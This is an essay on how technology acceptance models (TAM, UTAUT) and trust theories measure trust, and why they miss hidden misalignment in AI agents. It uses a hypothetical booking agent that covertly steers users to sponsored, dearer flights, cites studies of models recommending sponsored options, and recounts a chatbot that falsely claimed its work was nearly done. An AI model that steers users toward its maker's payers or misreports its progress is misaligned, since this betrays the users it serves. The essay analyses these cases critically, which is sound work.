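# How technology acceptance research models trust, and why the models misfit capable AI agents

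## What trust means, and when it is warranted

Technology acceptance research studies why people adopt new technology. It developed within information systems in the 1980s, when firms were buying office software that their staff ignored. Researchers mainly use questionnaires to explain adoption by what people believe about a system, such as whether it helps them in their job and is easy to use. Trust-in-automation research instead studies people such as pilots and plant operators, who already have an automatic system and must decide how much to rely on it. In the early 2000s, researchers began to combine the two fields by adding trust to the acceptance models as another belief.

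Most of this research was about tools. A word processor can be clumsy and an alarm can fail, but neither makes choices that could favor its maker over its user. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that carries out many-step tasks with tools and little step-by-step instruction, may have to make such choices, for example when it books a flight and one of the airlines pays its maker. A user can judge the agent's skill correctly and still be wrong about whose interests it serves. Whether a model of trust can represent that mistake depends on its definition of trust.

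### Four terms that come apart

Acceptance is a person's intention to use a technology, or the use itself. In 2004, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who accepts a medical AI's predictions. Trustworthiness is a property of the system rather than its user, and means that the system deserves trust for a given task.

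Acceptance, trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. An accountant whose firm insists on a forecasting program enters the figures every morning, then works out the forecast by hand because she knows the program is poor. She has accepted the program but neither trusts it nor relies on it. A retired man who has given up driving trusts his daughter's satnav to guide him safely through any strange city, though its maps are ten years old and he has no occasion to use it. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* gives an example of reliance alone, in which a walker crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes puts his weight on ground he does not trust, testing it before each step. The ground is not trustworthy, and it is not a technology that anyone could adopt. A sound climbing rope in an unopened packet is trustworthy even if nobody ever uses it.

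People can therefore use a system heavily without trusting it, or trust it when it does not deserve their trust. More use is also not always better. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) sets the design objective as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance, meaning that people rely on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

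Much of the later research on trust in technology borrows from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about colleagues in organisations. The paper defines trust as a person's willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trustor expects the other to do something that matters to her, and accepts the vulnerability whether or not she can watch or control them. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. This is not trust, because she runs no risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his predictability makes employees unwilling to bring it to him.

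In this model trust grows from three beliefs about the other party, together with the trustor's general propensity to trust:

- **Ability** is skill within some domain. It does not carry over, and a firm may trust an analyst with its figures while keeping him away from an important customer.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party wants to do the trustor good, apart from any profit in it.
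- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone whose only principle is profit at any cost would normally fail, however consistently he followed it.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately. A possible mentor may know the company well and have a reputation for integrity, but a junior employee would still hesitate to tell him about her mistakes if he had no attachment to her, because he might use what he learned to help the company at her expense. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most at the start, when third parties can vouch for it, and benevolence to matter more as the trustor experiences how the other party treats her.

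All three are perceptions. For integrity, the paper states explicitly that the perceived level is what matters, whatever produced the perception. This is sensible for a theory of why one person trusts another, but it also means that an honest adviser and an accomplished fraud could score the same on all three.

### When trust is warranted

The computer science paper *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in a way that connects the user's attitude to the system itself. In this definition, trust in an AI system always concerns a "contract", a behaviour that the user expects of the system, such as accurate predictions or equal treatment of different groups. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A person trusts the system to that contract if she perceives it as trustworthy in that respect and accepts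 vulnerability to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. The counterfactual test is whether her trust would change if the system's capability to keep the contract changed.

Suppose a user trusts a prediction program because its screens look good. Products with large budgets tend to have both good screens and good models, so trust and accuracy may well rise together across the market. But if someone reduced this program's accuracy and left the screens alone, her trust would stay the same. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program happens to be accurate. In an experiment described by Jacovi and colleagues, the researcher measures trust, then degrades or improves the system (or replaces it with an oracle that is always right), and measures trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

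Warranted trust can come from seeing that a system reasons as it should, or from its record. A record supports trust only to the extent that the evaluation behind it is sound. In the strict version, an evaluation is sound only if a system could not pass it without being able to keep the contract. For example, a long run of accurate diagnoses is little evidence that a system will protect privacy.

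*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) points out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them does not justify any particular level of trust. If a system's accuracy falls from 95 to 50 per cent and a user's confidence in it falls only from 95 to 90, her trust responds to the drop in accuracy but is still far too high. Warranted trust therefore has to match the system's trustworthiness as well as being caused by it.

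Philosophers usually make a different distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* separates justified trust, which is rational and may rest on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose target really is trustworthy. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) identify both senses in the phrase "justified trust". They write that the assistant's actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but users have only their evidence to go on, and much of the paper therefore concerns trust that is well founded in light of that evidence. Trust can be either justified or well-grounded without being both. Someone who buys a bad used car because of an expertly forged service history has justified trust that is not well-grounded, while the reverse is true of someone who trusts a sound car because of its colour. Neither buyer's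 trust is warranted in the causal sense, because the car's soundness did not produce it.

### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues also distinguish users' trust in competence from their trust in alignment, and apply both kinds to the assistant and its developer.

| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It can do what it is supposed to do | It fits the user's values and interests |
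| Developer | It has the skill to build an assistant that works | It has the skill, motives and commitments to build one that serves the user |

Competence corresponds to ability in the 1995 scheme, and alignment covers both integrity and benevolence. A single alignment score can therefore hide differences between the two. For example, a developer that openly announced its commissions would show some integrity but no particular benevolence.

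The developer's row sets this account apart. An assistant can be misaligned by accident or on purpose. A medical assistant trained on a web forum where non-experts swap advice, for example, might give convincing but unsafe answers that its developer never wanted. In the paper's example of deliberate misalignment, a user thinks of her assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to her taste, but it is designed to favour flights and hotels from companies that have paid for access to her. The assistant is working as designed, and she is badly placed to notice the problem because the developer knows what the system optimises for and she doesn't. The paper therefore calls for evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside oversight.

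Jacovi and colleagues treat trust based on a developer's incentives as trust between people by proxy, and their definition of warrant does not apply to it. Their notion of a contract closes much of the serious gap this seems to leave for a paid-for booking. "Choose the flight that is best for me" describes behaviour, so a system can keep or break that contract whatever anyone's motives were. They also say that a developer's intentions are reflected in which contracts the system is able to keep.

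### Trusting something that has no motives

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to speak of trusting AI. They build on a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Annette Baier, that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance, such as reliance on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) argues that a user can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to what it does. But the system bears her no goodwill and cannot answer for its actions, so it has neither the motives that trust requires nor the capacity to betray. Ryan therefore classes her prediction about its performance as reliance. He also has a practical worry that calling AI trustworthy shifts responsibility away from the people who develop and use it.

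Manzini and colleagues concede that AI systems have no motives and cannot truly betray a user, but they argue that the concept of trust can still apply. Reliance, in the philosophers' sense, suits things that behave with almost lawlike regularity. AI systems are opaque and complex, and they have some freedom in how they carry out a task, so a user cannot simply assume they will perform as they have before. She faces the kind of uncertainty that calls for trust between people, and trust can be defined by that uncertainty without any claim about the machine's inner life. Nguyen extends trust further, to plain objects. On his account, to trust a rope is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable.

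Uncertainty alone cannot explain trust, since the weather is uncertain too and nobody trusts it. But the dispute matters less for commercial agents than one might expect. Ryan wants attention on the companies, which have motives and can let people down. Both sides therefore have reason to care who profits from a booking, and a questionnaire that covered only the software's performance would be too narrow for either.

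### The two booking agents

Manzini and colleagues define agency as the ability to carry out a sequence of actions over an extended period towards a high-level goal, such as organising a birthday party, without anyone specifying each step. In 2024 they wrote that highly capable assistants of this kind did not yet exist. As of late 2026, agents book hotels and debug code. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) describes systems in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input with little checking in between. When an agent shops, its language model chooses among the options that satisfy the request.

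Two hypothetical travel agents of this kind, A and B, each handle 100 trips for a user and make five errors that she can see, such as a wrong date. A picks the best flight on all of its other 95 bookings. B picks the best flight on 65 of its other 95, and on the remaining 30 it picks a flight that costs $40 more, from an airline that pays B's developer. The user cannot see this.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
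|---|---|---|
| Trips handled | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the user could see | 5 | 5 |
| Valid bookings | 95 | 95 |
| Best flight chosen | 95 | 65 |
| Dearer flight from a paying airline | 0 | 30 |
| Hidden cost to the user | 0 dollars | 1,200 dollars |

The example is mild compared with what researchers have measured. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) set out to reproduce a study by Wu and colleagues, which tested 23 leading models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price after a soft nudge to do so. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes experiments by Salvi and colleagues in which 2,012 participants shopped for e-books. Sponsored titles made up 61.2 per cent of selections through a conversational AI and 22.4 per cent through ordinary search, and most participants did not detect the steering. Liu's own travel audit finds a smaller effect, 7.7 extra steered acceptances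 per 100 paired sessions in the main test, but language models played the travellers, so the figure may not apply to human customers.

Agents can differ in this way even when no money changes hands. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models identical hotel-booking tasks, and the average nightly price each model chose ranged from $247 to $393. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict what they chose. An agent's skill at booking is therefore poor evidence of whose preferences its bookings serve.

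B need not lie, either. It can state only true facts about a flight and leave out a cheaper one. The flight may even look like a good buy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a shopping agent that favours a more expensive seller because the seller has a deal with the agent's company, but still finds a price below the user's maximum. The paper calls that agent helpful and in breach of its duty of loyalty.

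The user has the same evidence about A and B, so her trust in both is equally justified in the evidential sense, but it is well-grounded only in A. Under the causal test, whether her trust is warranted depends on the contract. If the contract is "make valid bookings", her trust in either agent may be warranted, because it would fall if the visible errors rose from five to fifty. If the contract is "choose the best flight for me", then even though A deserves her trust, that trust is unwarranted, because it would not change if someone replaced A with B.

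Sales figures would not help her because, as Liu observes, a trial that counts completed bookings shows the same gain whether an agent has found travellers a better match or steered them to a worse one. Counting bookings is a legitimate way to study uptake, and a model built to predict uptake can do so well without distinguishing the two agents. To assess whether trust is warranted, researchers would need a model with at least one variable that differs between A and B.

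## The Technology Acceptance Model

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) is the best-known model of why people adopt computer systems. Its two main variables are both beliefs held by the user. Fred Davis developed the model in his doctoral thesis at MIT in the mid-1980s. The questionnaires that made it famous appeared in Davis (1989), *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*.

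### The problem of unused software

*User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw, 1989) pointed out that computer systems cannot improve an organisation's performance if nobody uses them. At the time, many managers and professionals resisted them. *Quo vadis, TAM?* (Benbasat and Barki, 2007) recounts Davis's story of a well-known software developer who asked him why people made so little use of a new system with a very well-designed interface. It turned out that they did not think the system was useful, so awkward design was not the only reason people avoided new systems.

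Davis started from the theory of reasoned action, a general theory of behaviour by the psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen. In that theory, a person's beliefs about an action shape her attitude to it, her attitude and the social pressure on her shape her intention, and her intention leads to the action. A researcher who applies it has to find out afresh which beliefs matter for each kind of action. Davis proposed two that would serve for any computer system at work:

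- **Perceived usefulness** is the degree to which a person believes that using the system would improve her job performance.
- **Perceived ease of use** is the degree to which she believes that using it would be free of effort.

Believing that a system is useful and believing that it is easy to use both strengthen a person's intention to use it, and that intention leads to use. Ease of use also strengthens the intention indirectly, by making the system seem more useful. An accounts clerk who finds a spreadsheet easy to use will expect to get more done with it, so she will rate it as more useful. The original version of the model placed the user's attitude between the two beliefs and the intention, but attitude explained only part of the beliefs' effect, and later versions often left it out.

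### The validation studies

Perceived usefulness is a construct, a quantity researchers cannot observe directly. They infer it from questionnaire answers. Few good questionnaires for this existed, and Davis's 1989 paper is mainly about building one. He wrote candidate statements, had people sort them by meaning, and tested them with 152 users and four programs.

In the first study, 112 staff at an IBM laboratory in Toronto rated an email system and a file editor already available to them. In the second, 40 MBA students rated two graphics programs after a short trial, using scales that Davis had cut from ten statements each to six. For one of the programs, the usefulness statements included "Using CHART-MASTER in my job would enable me to accomplish tasks more quickly" and "I would find CHART-MASTER useful in my job". The ease-of-use statements included "Learning to operate CHART-MASTER would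 be easy for me". Respondents marked how likely each statement was to be true.

The final scales had reliabilities of .98 for usefulness and .94 for ease of use. Reliability here means how closely a person's answers to the statements in one scale agree with each other, and its maximum is 1. Both beliefs also correlated with use:

| | Current use, as users reported it (first study) | Future use, as users predicted it (second study) |
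|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness | .63 | .85 |
| Perceived ease of use | .45 | .59 |

Usefulness mattered more than ease of use in both studies. People will put up with an awkward program if it does something they need, but they have little interest in an easy one that does nothing for them. The .85 correlation is between two sets of answers from the same people about programs they had barely tried. It shows that people who call a program useful also expect to use it, but not whether they will actually use it.

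The companion study by Davis and colleagues followed 107 users for 14 weeks. Their intentions after a one-hour introduction to a system correlated .35 with their use of it 14 weeks later, accounting for about 12 per cent of the variation in use. Intentions at the end of the period correlated .63 with use, accounting for about 40 per cent of the variation, but by then people knew their own habits. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in these later intentions. The small effect of ease of use had faded, and other people's opinions had no effect.

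Users in that study reported their own use, and people can misremember or flatter themselves. Szajna (1996), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, therefore measured email users' beliefs and intentions, then their actual use 15 weeks later. Szajna found the model valuable for predicting intentions, but concluded that self-reported use may not be an adequate substitute for actual use. Straub, Limayem and Karahanna-Evaristo (1995), in *Measuring System Usage*, had already compared users' reports with computer records and tested TAM against both. Venkatesh, Davis and Morris (2007), in *Dead Or Alive?*, cite that paper for the concern that intentions may not predict real behaviour, but they judge that other research, including some of their own, supports the model's predictions.

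Computer records are better evidence of acceptance than users' memories, but like sales figures, they do not show whether a system served its user well.

### Usefulness as a belief

Davis deliberately measured a belief. In discussing his results, he notes that several studies had found gaps between how well people thought they performed with a system and how well they actually did. He argues that the belief is what matters for a theory of adoption. Someone who does not think a program would improve her work is unlikely to use it, even if it would.

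Davis also considers the opposite error, that people may overrate a system and adopt one that makes their work worse. He concludes that acceptance is not always a goal, and that it is undesirable when a system brings no real gain in performance. The field's founding paper thus already contains the warning that later critics gave, though its model has no variable for real gains.

Davis later studied this error himself. *Comment on Benbasat and Barki’s “Quo Vadis TAM” article* (Goodhue, 2007) describes production-planning experiments that Davis ran with Jeffrey Kottemann in 1994. Participants could choose a what-if analysis tool that suited the task badly over a decision rule that suited it well.

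Goodhue also describes a study of American tax inspectors by Brian Pentland, from the same year as Davis's paper. The inspectors had received a new software package for auditing tax returns, and many used it extensively, so the whole package would have counted as a success in an acceptance study. Pentland compared their use with the time they spent on each case and the money they brought in per hour, and found no overall connection. But inspectors who used the word processor and tax calculator more tended to perform better, while those who used the database and spreadsheet more tended to perform worse.

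The model does not include trust. None of the twelve statements is about who made the program, what the maker gains from it, or whether its failure could harm the user. Mayer and colleagues base trust on beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. Perceived usefulness is TAM's closest counterpart to ability, and TAM has no counterpart to the other two. Omitting trust was reasonable in 1989, because Chart-Master drew the chart its user asked for and its maker had nothing to gain from which chart she chose.

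### Rebuilding the model from newspapers

TAM's results have held up in many studies, across many technologies and several countries. Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, suspected that the English language might account for part of this consistency. If people habitually use the words "easy", "useful" and "use" in the same contexts, answers to questions containing those words may correlate whatever system the questions are about. To test this, they tried to reproduce Davis's results without surveying anyone.

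They began with two collections of articles from 1998 to 2007, one of 84,836 articles from business publications such as *The Wall Street Journal* and *Forbes*, and one of 162,929 from general newspapers. Another project had gathered the articles because they mentioned the chief executives of large companies, so they had nothing to do with TAM.

Next they applied latent semantic analysis, a method that infers how closely words are related from the contexts they appear in. It records how often each word occurs in each article in a large table, then compresses the table into a few hundred dimensions. Each word has a position on every dimension, and words from similar contexts end up close together, even if they never occur in the same article. *A Guide to Text Analysis with Latent Semantic Analysis in R* (Gefen, Endicott and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Cheval Blanc, a very expensive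 wine, and Franzia, which is sold in boxes. Few writers would mention both, but the method can connect them because both names occur near words such as "merlot".

Gefen and Larsen gave each of Davis's questionnaire statements a position in 500 dimensions by adding up the positions of its words, so each statement became a column of 500 numbers. In an ordinary survey, a statement also yields a column of numbers, one from each respondent. Gefen and Larsen could therefore treat the 500 dimensions as 500 respondents and run the same statistics that Davis had run.

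The statements fell into the model's three groups: usefulness, ease of use and intended use. Gefen and Larsen had to drop four of the 15 statements because each straddled two groups, a common step in TAM studies. With the business articles, the remaining usefulness statements had a reliability of .95, close to the .98 that Davis obtained from people. Usefulness also predicted intended use. Together, usefulness and ease of use explained 53 per cent of the variation in intended use in both collections.

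A second comparison suggests that TAM is more than a fact about English, which is all the evidence so far might seem to show. Gefen had published a survey of online book and CD buyers in 2003, including the correlations between all their answers, so he and Larsen could compare real answers with newspaper data for the same statements. The first three rows of the table give the strength of each link in the model.

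| | Survey answers | Business articles | General news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | .67 | .62 | .68 |
| Ease of use to intention | .31 | −.14 | −.09 |
| Usefulness to intention | .48 | .16 | .03 |
| Variation in intention explained | 67% | 2% | 0% |

Word patterns in the newspapers reproduced the link between the two beliefs almost exactly, but the links to intention nearly disappeared. The survey data also fitted the model significantly better than the newspaper data did. People's answers therefore contained information about their intentions that was missing from the word patterns, and the dramatic first result seems to depend on how Davis's statements were worded. Gefen and Larsen stress that they do not mean to discredit TAM, and they propose a statistical control for the effect of wording.

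Their result weakens one common argument for the model. Researchers often take high reliability and a familiar pattern of correlations as signs that a questionnaire has measured something about the system in front of the user. But they can reproduce much of that pattern from newspaper articles, with no user and no system. One explanation for part of the pattern is that easy tools are often more useful, and journalists know this. Researchers still can't learn anything about the particular tool they are studying from that general fact.

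### The criticisms of 2007

By 2007 TAM so dominated its field that the *Journal of the Association for Information Systems* gave it a special issue, in which several contributors wanted researchers to move on. Benbasat and Barki accepted that 17 years of studies had shown with near certainty that perceived usefulness influences use. They complained that designers could learn from those studies only that "usefulness is useful", because few had examined what makes a system useful.

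Researchers had extended the model, but mostly by adding more beliefs and feelings, such as trust, computer anxiety and playfulness. Benbasat and Barki thought this explained one set of perceptions by another. Because researchers all used the same constructs and scales, their papers seemed to build on each other, which Benbasat and Barki called an illusion of progress. They saw even the large synthesis of 2003, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, as a return to the psychology that TAM was meant to simplify. Among other things, they recommended measuring usefulness "beyond perceptions where possible", so that researchers could identify systems that actually help as well as systems that people think will help.

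Richard Bagozzi, one of Davis's co-authors in 1989, argued in *The Legacy of the Technology Acceptance Model and a Proposal for a Paradigm Shift* (2007) that such a simple model could not explain decisions about every kind of technology and every kind of user. He also objected that it treats use as the final goal, when people normally use a technology to achieve something else. This objection matters for trust because Lee and See define trust in terms of the user's goals, and a model that stops at use cannot show whether the user achieved them.

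Venkatesh and colleagues, including Davis, defended TAM but agreed that further replications with minor changes were a dead end. They regarded the model's simplicity as a strength. Researchers had applied it to more than 50 technologies, and it had compared well with more complex rivals. Goodhue shared many of the critics' worries, but recalled that the field had badly needed a convincing explanation of why people use systems and that Davis had supplied one. Benbasat and Barki themselves wrote that TAM had fulfilled its original purpose.

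The defence is sound if the aim is to forecast use. A manager who wants to know whether staff will take up a new program can learn a lot from a dozen questions, even if the staff's beliefs about it are inaccurate. But it is a mistake to treat the forecast as a judgment of the program's value. Goodhue thought that virtually all TAM research made this mistake by assuming, openly or not, that more use is better. He proposed instead that a technology improves performance only if people use it and it fits their task.

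### The booking agents under TAM

Suppose the user of the two booking agents arranges travel for her firm and fills in Davis's questionnaire after booking 100 trips with each. She has seen equally few errors from both and found them equally easy to instruct, so she gives each 6 out of 7 on every statement.

Most of her answers are accurate. B is as easy to use as A, and it lets her finish her work just as quickly. She rates B too highly on job performance, because keeping the travel bill down is part of her job and B has added $1,200 to it. But she does not know about the $1,200, so it cannot affect her answer. TAM predicts that she will intend to use both agents equally and then do so, which is probably right. Computer records, which Szajna recommends using instead of self-reports, would confirm it by showing 100 trips for each agent.

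If her firm's auditor discovered the airline's payments, she would presumably rate B as less useful, and TAM would then predict that she would use it less. The model can therefore account for steering that the user knows about. Hidden steering changes none of its variables, and the airline keeps paying B's developer for as long as the steering stays hidden.

Benbasat and Barki's proposal to measure usefulness objectively would help only with the right measure. Hours saved and valid bookings are both objective, but A and B tie on both. Goodhue's test of fit could also miss the difference if it covered only the agents' functions, since B can search, compare and book as well as A can. Unlike the tax inspectors' spreadsheet, which suited their work poorly, B is a good tool for the task but sometimes serves someone else's interests. To tell the agents apart, a researcher would have to compare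 each booking with the other flights on sale at the time.

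## The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology

By 2003 TAM had several well-known rivals, and researchers studying a new system had to choose one model or pick variables from several. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight models using data from the same employees and merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). Fred Davis, who had created TAM, co-wrote the paper. Unlike the original TAM, UTAUT accounts for other people's opinions of a system and whether the employer requires its use. Both matter for trust in AI, since an employee may start using an AI agent because her manager recommends or requires it.

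### Merging eight models

The eight models were TAM, the theory of reasoned action that Davis built TAM on, a successor to that theory, a hybrid of the successor and TAM, and one model each of motivation, PC use, the spread of innovations and social learning. Together they had 32 variables, many of them near-duplicates. For example, TAM's "perceived usefulness" and innovation diffusion theory's "relative advantage" were both measured with statements about getting tasks done more quickly.

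Venkatesh and colleagues reduced the 32 variables to four determinants, all of them beliefs held by the user.

| Determinant | What the user believes | Who showed the strongest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The system will help her do better in her job | Men and younger workers |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | Women, older workers and beginners |
| Social influence | People important to her think she should use it | Women, older workers and beginners, where use was compulsory |
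| Facilitating conditions | The organisation and its equipment support its use | Older workers with more experience |

The first three determinants shape the intention to use a system. Intention and facilitating conditions shape actual use. The last column reflects the model's four moderators: gender, age, experience with the system, and how voluntary its use is. A moderator changes the strength of another variable's effect. Venkatesh and colleagues left out attitude, anxiety and users' confidence in their own skill because these added nothing to the prediction once the model included performance and effort expectancy.

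### The field data

The first data came from 215 employees in four organisations that were introducing new software. An entertainment company and a telecoms company let staff decide whether to use it, while a bank and a public agency made it compulsory. Employees filled in a questionnaire after training, then again one month and three months after the software's introduction. System logs recorded how long each person used the software over six months, and it logged off idle users so that an open window did not count as use. Venkatesh and colleagues then repeated the study with 133 employees in two more organisations.

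The eight older models explained between 17 and 53 per cent of the variation in employees' intentions. The paper's main figure for UTAUT is 70 per cent, but this depends heavily on the method of analysis. All the percentages below include a correction for the number of variables in the model.

| Variation explained | First four organisations | Two further organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Intention, all three questionnaires pooled, with moderators | 69% | 70% |
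| Intention, all three pooled, without moderators | 27% | 30% |
| Intention, each questionnaire separately, with moderators | 45–46% | 46–48% |
| Use, all three pooled, with moderators | 47% | 48% |

Pooling counts each employee three times, and Venkatesh and colleagues caution that errors in one person's answers may be related. The moderators enter the model in interactions of up to five variables, such as the effect of social influence on older women with little experience of a compulsory system. If a manager surveys her staff only once, the model will therefore probably explain somewhat less than half of the variation in their intentions, which is still a good result for a short questionnaire. The figures for use come from computer records.

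Venkatesh, Thong and Xu (2012), in *Consumer Acceptance and Use of Information Technology*, adapted the model to people who choose and pay for their own technology. Their version, UTAUT2, adds three determinants: hedonic motivation (the pleasure of using the technology), price value (how the user weighs its perceived benefits against its cost) and habit (the tendency to use it automatically). They dropped voluntariness because consumers are free to choose whether to use a technology. In a survey of 1,512 users of mobile internet, the additions raised the explained variation in intention from 56 to 74 per cent, and in use from 40 to 52 per cent. They also report that most researchers who apply UTAUT use only part of it and tend to drop the moderators, which contributed more than half of the original 70 per cent.

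### Employees who use AI

For *Revisiting UTAUT for the Age of AI*, Wolfe, Price and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,257 employees of a multinational consulting firm. They put attitude, anxiety and confidence back into the model, arguing that AI can threaten people's professional identity in ways that earlier office software did not.

Just over half of the employees (1,256 people) used AI tools at work. The share ranged from 50 per cent of consultants to 70 per cent of directors, which is a small effect statistically. It did not vary reliably with region or years of experience. Only the AI users answered the UTAUT questions. Performance expectancy correlated .30 with their intention to keep using AI, compared with .38 to .44 in the original 2003 study. But the intention scale was not very reliable, and most of these people already used AI often, so their intentions may have differed little.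 Seniority, experience and region were related to several of the beliefs, but each explained at most about 4 per cent of the variation in any belief.

The questionnaire went only to users, so the study cannot show why the other 1,001 employees were not users. Some may have had good reasons. One anxiety statement, which Wolfe and colleagues adapted from the 2003 questionnaire, is "I hesitate to use AI for fear of making mistakes I cannot correct". Such a fear is usually exaggerated when it is about a spreadsheet, but it may be accurate when it is about an agent that can send payments or delete files. Wolfe and colleagues describe anxiety as a barrier to acceptance and suggest that firms reduce it by having leaders set an example and by presenting AI as a help rather than a replacement. That advice is sensible if the anxiety is groundless, but an acceptance survey cannot establish whether it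 is.

### Six constructs and one attitude

UTAUT also assumes that people hold separate beliefs about a system, such as how useful it is and how easy it is to use. Pyae (2026), in *AI-Automation Tooling in Computer Engineering Education*, tested this with 103 engineering students in Thailand. In workshops of about two hours, the students learned to build automated workflows containing an AI agent on the n8n platform. They then rated twelve statements, two for each of six constructs from the TAM and UTAUT literature: performance expectancy, effort expectancy, intention, confidence in their own skill, enjoyment, and the quality of the system's output.

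Average ratings were high for every construct, between 4.0 and 4.3 out of 5, and so were the correlations between constructs, from .63 to .77. Pyae compared the answers with random data to see how many separate attitudes they could support, and found only one. A single factor accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. The students seem to have answered every question according to whether they liked the tool.

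The strongest of the fifteen correlations was between enjoyment and output quality. Students who had fun tended to rate the output as good, although output quality is the construct closest to a judgment of whether the system works. Two students commented on unreliable results, one calling the tool "too inconsistent", but the average output quality rating was still 4.16. Pyae concludes that such a rating is not evidence of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do.

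Pyae cautions that two statements per construct are too few to separate similar beliefs well, and that each student answered only once, in a single sitting, which tends to make a person's answers resemble each other. The survey also left out social influence and facilitating conditions, because everyone in the classroom had the same teachers and equipment. Pyae suggests that beginners lack the experience to tell usefulness from ease of use. Inexperience cannot be the whole explanation, because the employees in the 2003 study also answered straight after training, and their performance and effort expectancy correlated only .31. Those employees rated more statements and were judging software for their own jobs. The safest reading is that a short questionnaire after a demonstration measures general enthusiasm. As with Gefen and Larsen's newspaper data, neatly correlated answers may reveal little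 about the particular system.

Researchers have responded to AI mainly by adding to the models. *Why Artificial Intelligence Challenges the Foundations of Technology Acceptance Models*, a review of 12,048 publications from 1985 to 2025, found that TAM and UTAUT still account for nearly 70 per cent of studies. It identifies three streams in the newer work on AI, centred on trust, adoption and ethics. It leaves open whether trust, privacy and similar variables are adjustments to the old models or the basis of a new one. Adding variables alone would not solve the problem in the Thai data, because students who answer every question from one general attitude would probably answer questions about trust the same way.

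### Trust at second hand

The social influence questions cover whether people who matter to the user think she should use the system and whether management has supported it, but not how those people formed their opinions.

Suppose an employee trusts an AI agent because her manager does. Her social influence score would be the same whether or not the manager had checked the agent's work. If the manager checked a sample of it against the right answers, the employee's trust can be warranted even though she checked nothing herself, because the manager would probably have noticed if the agent were worse and not recommended it. But if the manager was repeating a sales presentation, the agent could get much worse without affecting the employee's trust.

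In the 2003 data, social influence affected intentions only where use was compulsory. Venkatesh and colleagues attribute this to compliance, in which employees adjust their intentions because someone can reward or punish them, whatever they think of the software. These employees can accept a system without trusting it. Where use is voluntary, Venkatesh and colleagues expect other people's opinions to work by changing what the user believes about the system. Trust could spread this way, but the effect would appear under performance expectancy, where a researcher could not separate beliefs based on hearsay from those based on experience.

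The effect of social influence had disappeared by the third month. Venkatesh and colleagues reason that people rely on others' opinions while they know little about a system, and then on their own experience. This shift protects users of a clumsy accounting program, but experience can only correct opinions about things users can observe. If users can't see an agent's fault, ten colleagues who recommend the agent after a year of use have no more evidence about that fault than one colleague has after a week.

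### Use as the measure of success

The final outcome in UTAUT is use, which the 2003 study measured as time logged in. At the bank and the public agency, employees rated their freedom to choose whether to use the software at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their intentions still predicted how long they used it about as well as intentions did where use was voluntary. But when a program is compulsory, employees may intend to use it mainly because they want to keep their jobs. Time is also an ambiguous measure of success, because an accountant who needs two hours for a task in a bad program logs more use than one who needs an hour in a good program.

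Voluntary use does not prove quality either. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 51 daily users of AI chatbots in three countries. One business owner had asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It kept saying the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She went on using it because she felt that AI had improved her life overall. A medical student who had received a made-up figure in investment advice said of the chatbot, "It isn't supposed to be reliable". The interviews show that people can knowingly keep using a system they consider unreliable, but not how common this is. The participants were also keen users in early 2025, before agents were widespread.

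The model has a different problem when the user is not the person at risk. A recruiter might use software that screens job applications and wrongly rejects many good candidates. It saves her hours, it is easy to use, her director approves of it and the help desk answers her calls. If her employer judges her by how quickly she fills posts, she could accurately give it top marks on all four determinants. One of the four performance expectancy statements is about her chances of getting a raise. The software harms the rejected applicants, but the model has no variable for them. Correcting the recruiter's beliefs would not help, because they are already accurate.

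Defenders of UTAUT can reply that it was meant to explain adoption, not to test safety. The 2003 paper supports them. It offers managers the model as a way to estimate whether people will adopt a new system, and it says the common assumption that use leads to good outcomes "remains to be tested".

As with TAM, that defends the forecast well, but the paper also recommends using the model to design training and marketing for people who are less inclined to use a system. Such training and marketing are meant to increase use, so anyone designing them needs a separate reason to think more use would be good. A firm could reasonably test an agent's work first, then use UTAUT to find out why staff avoid an agent that has passed.

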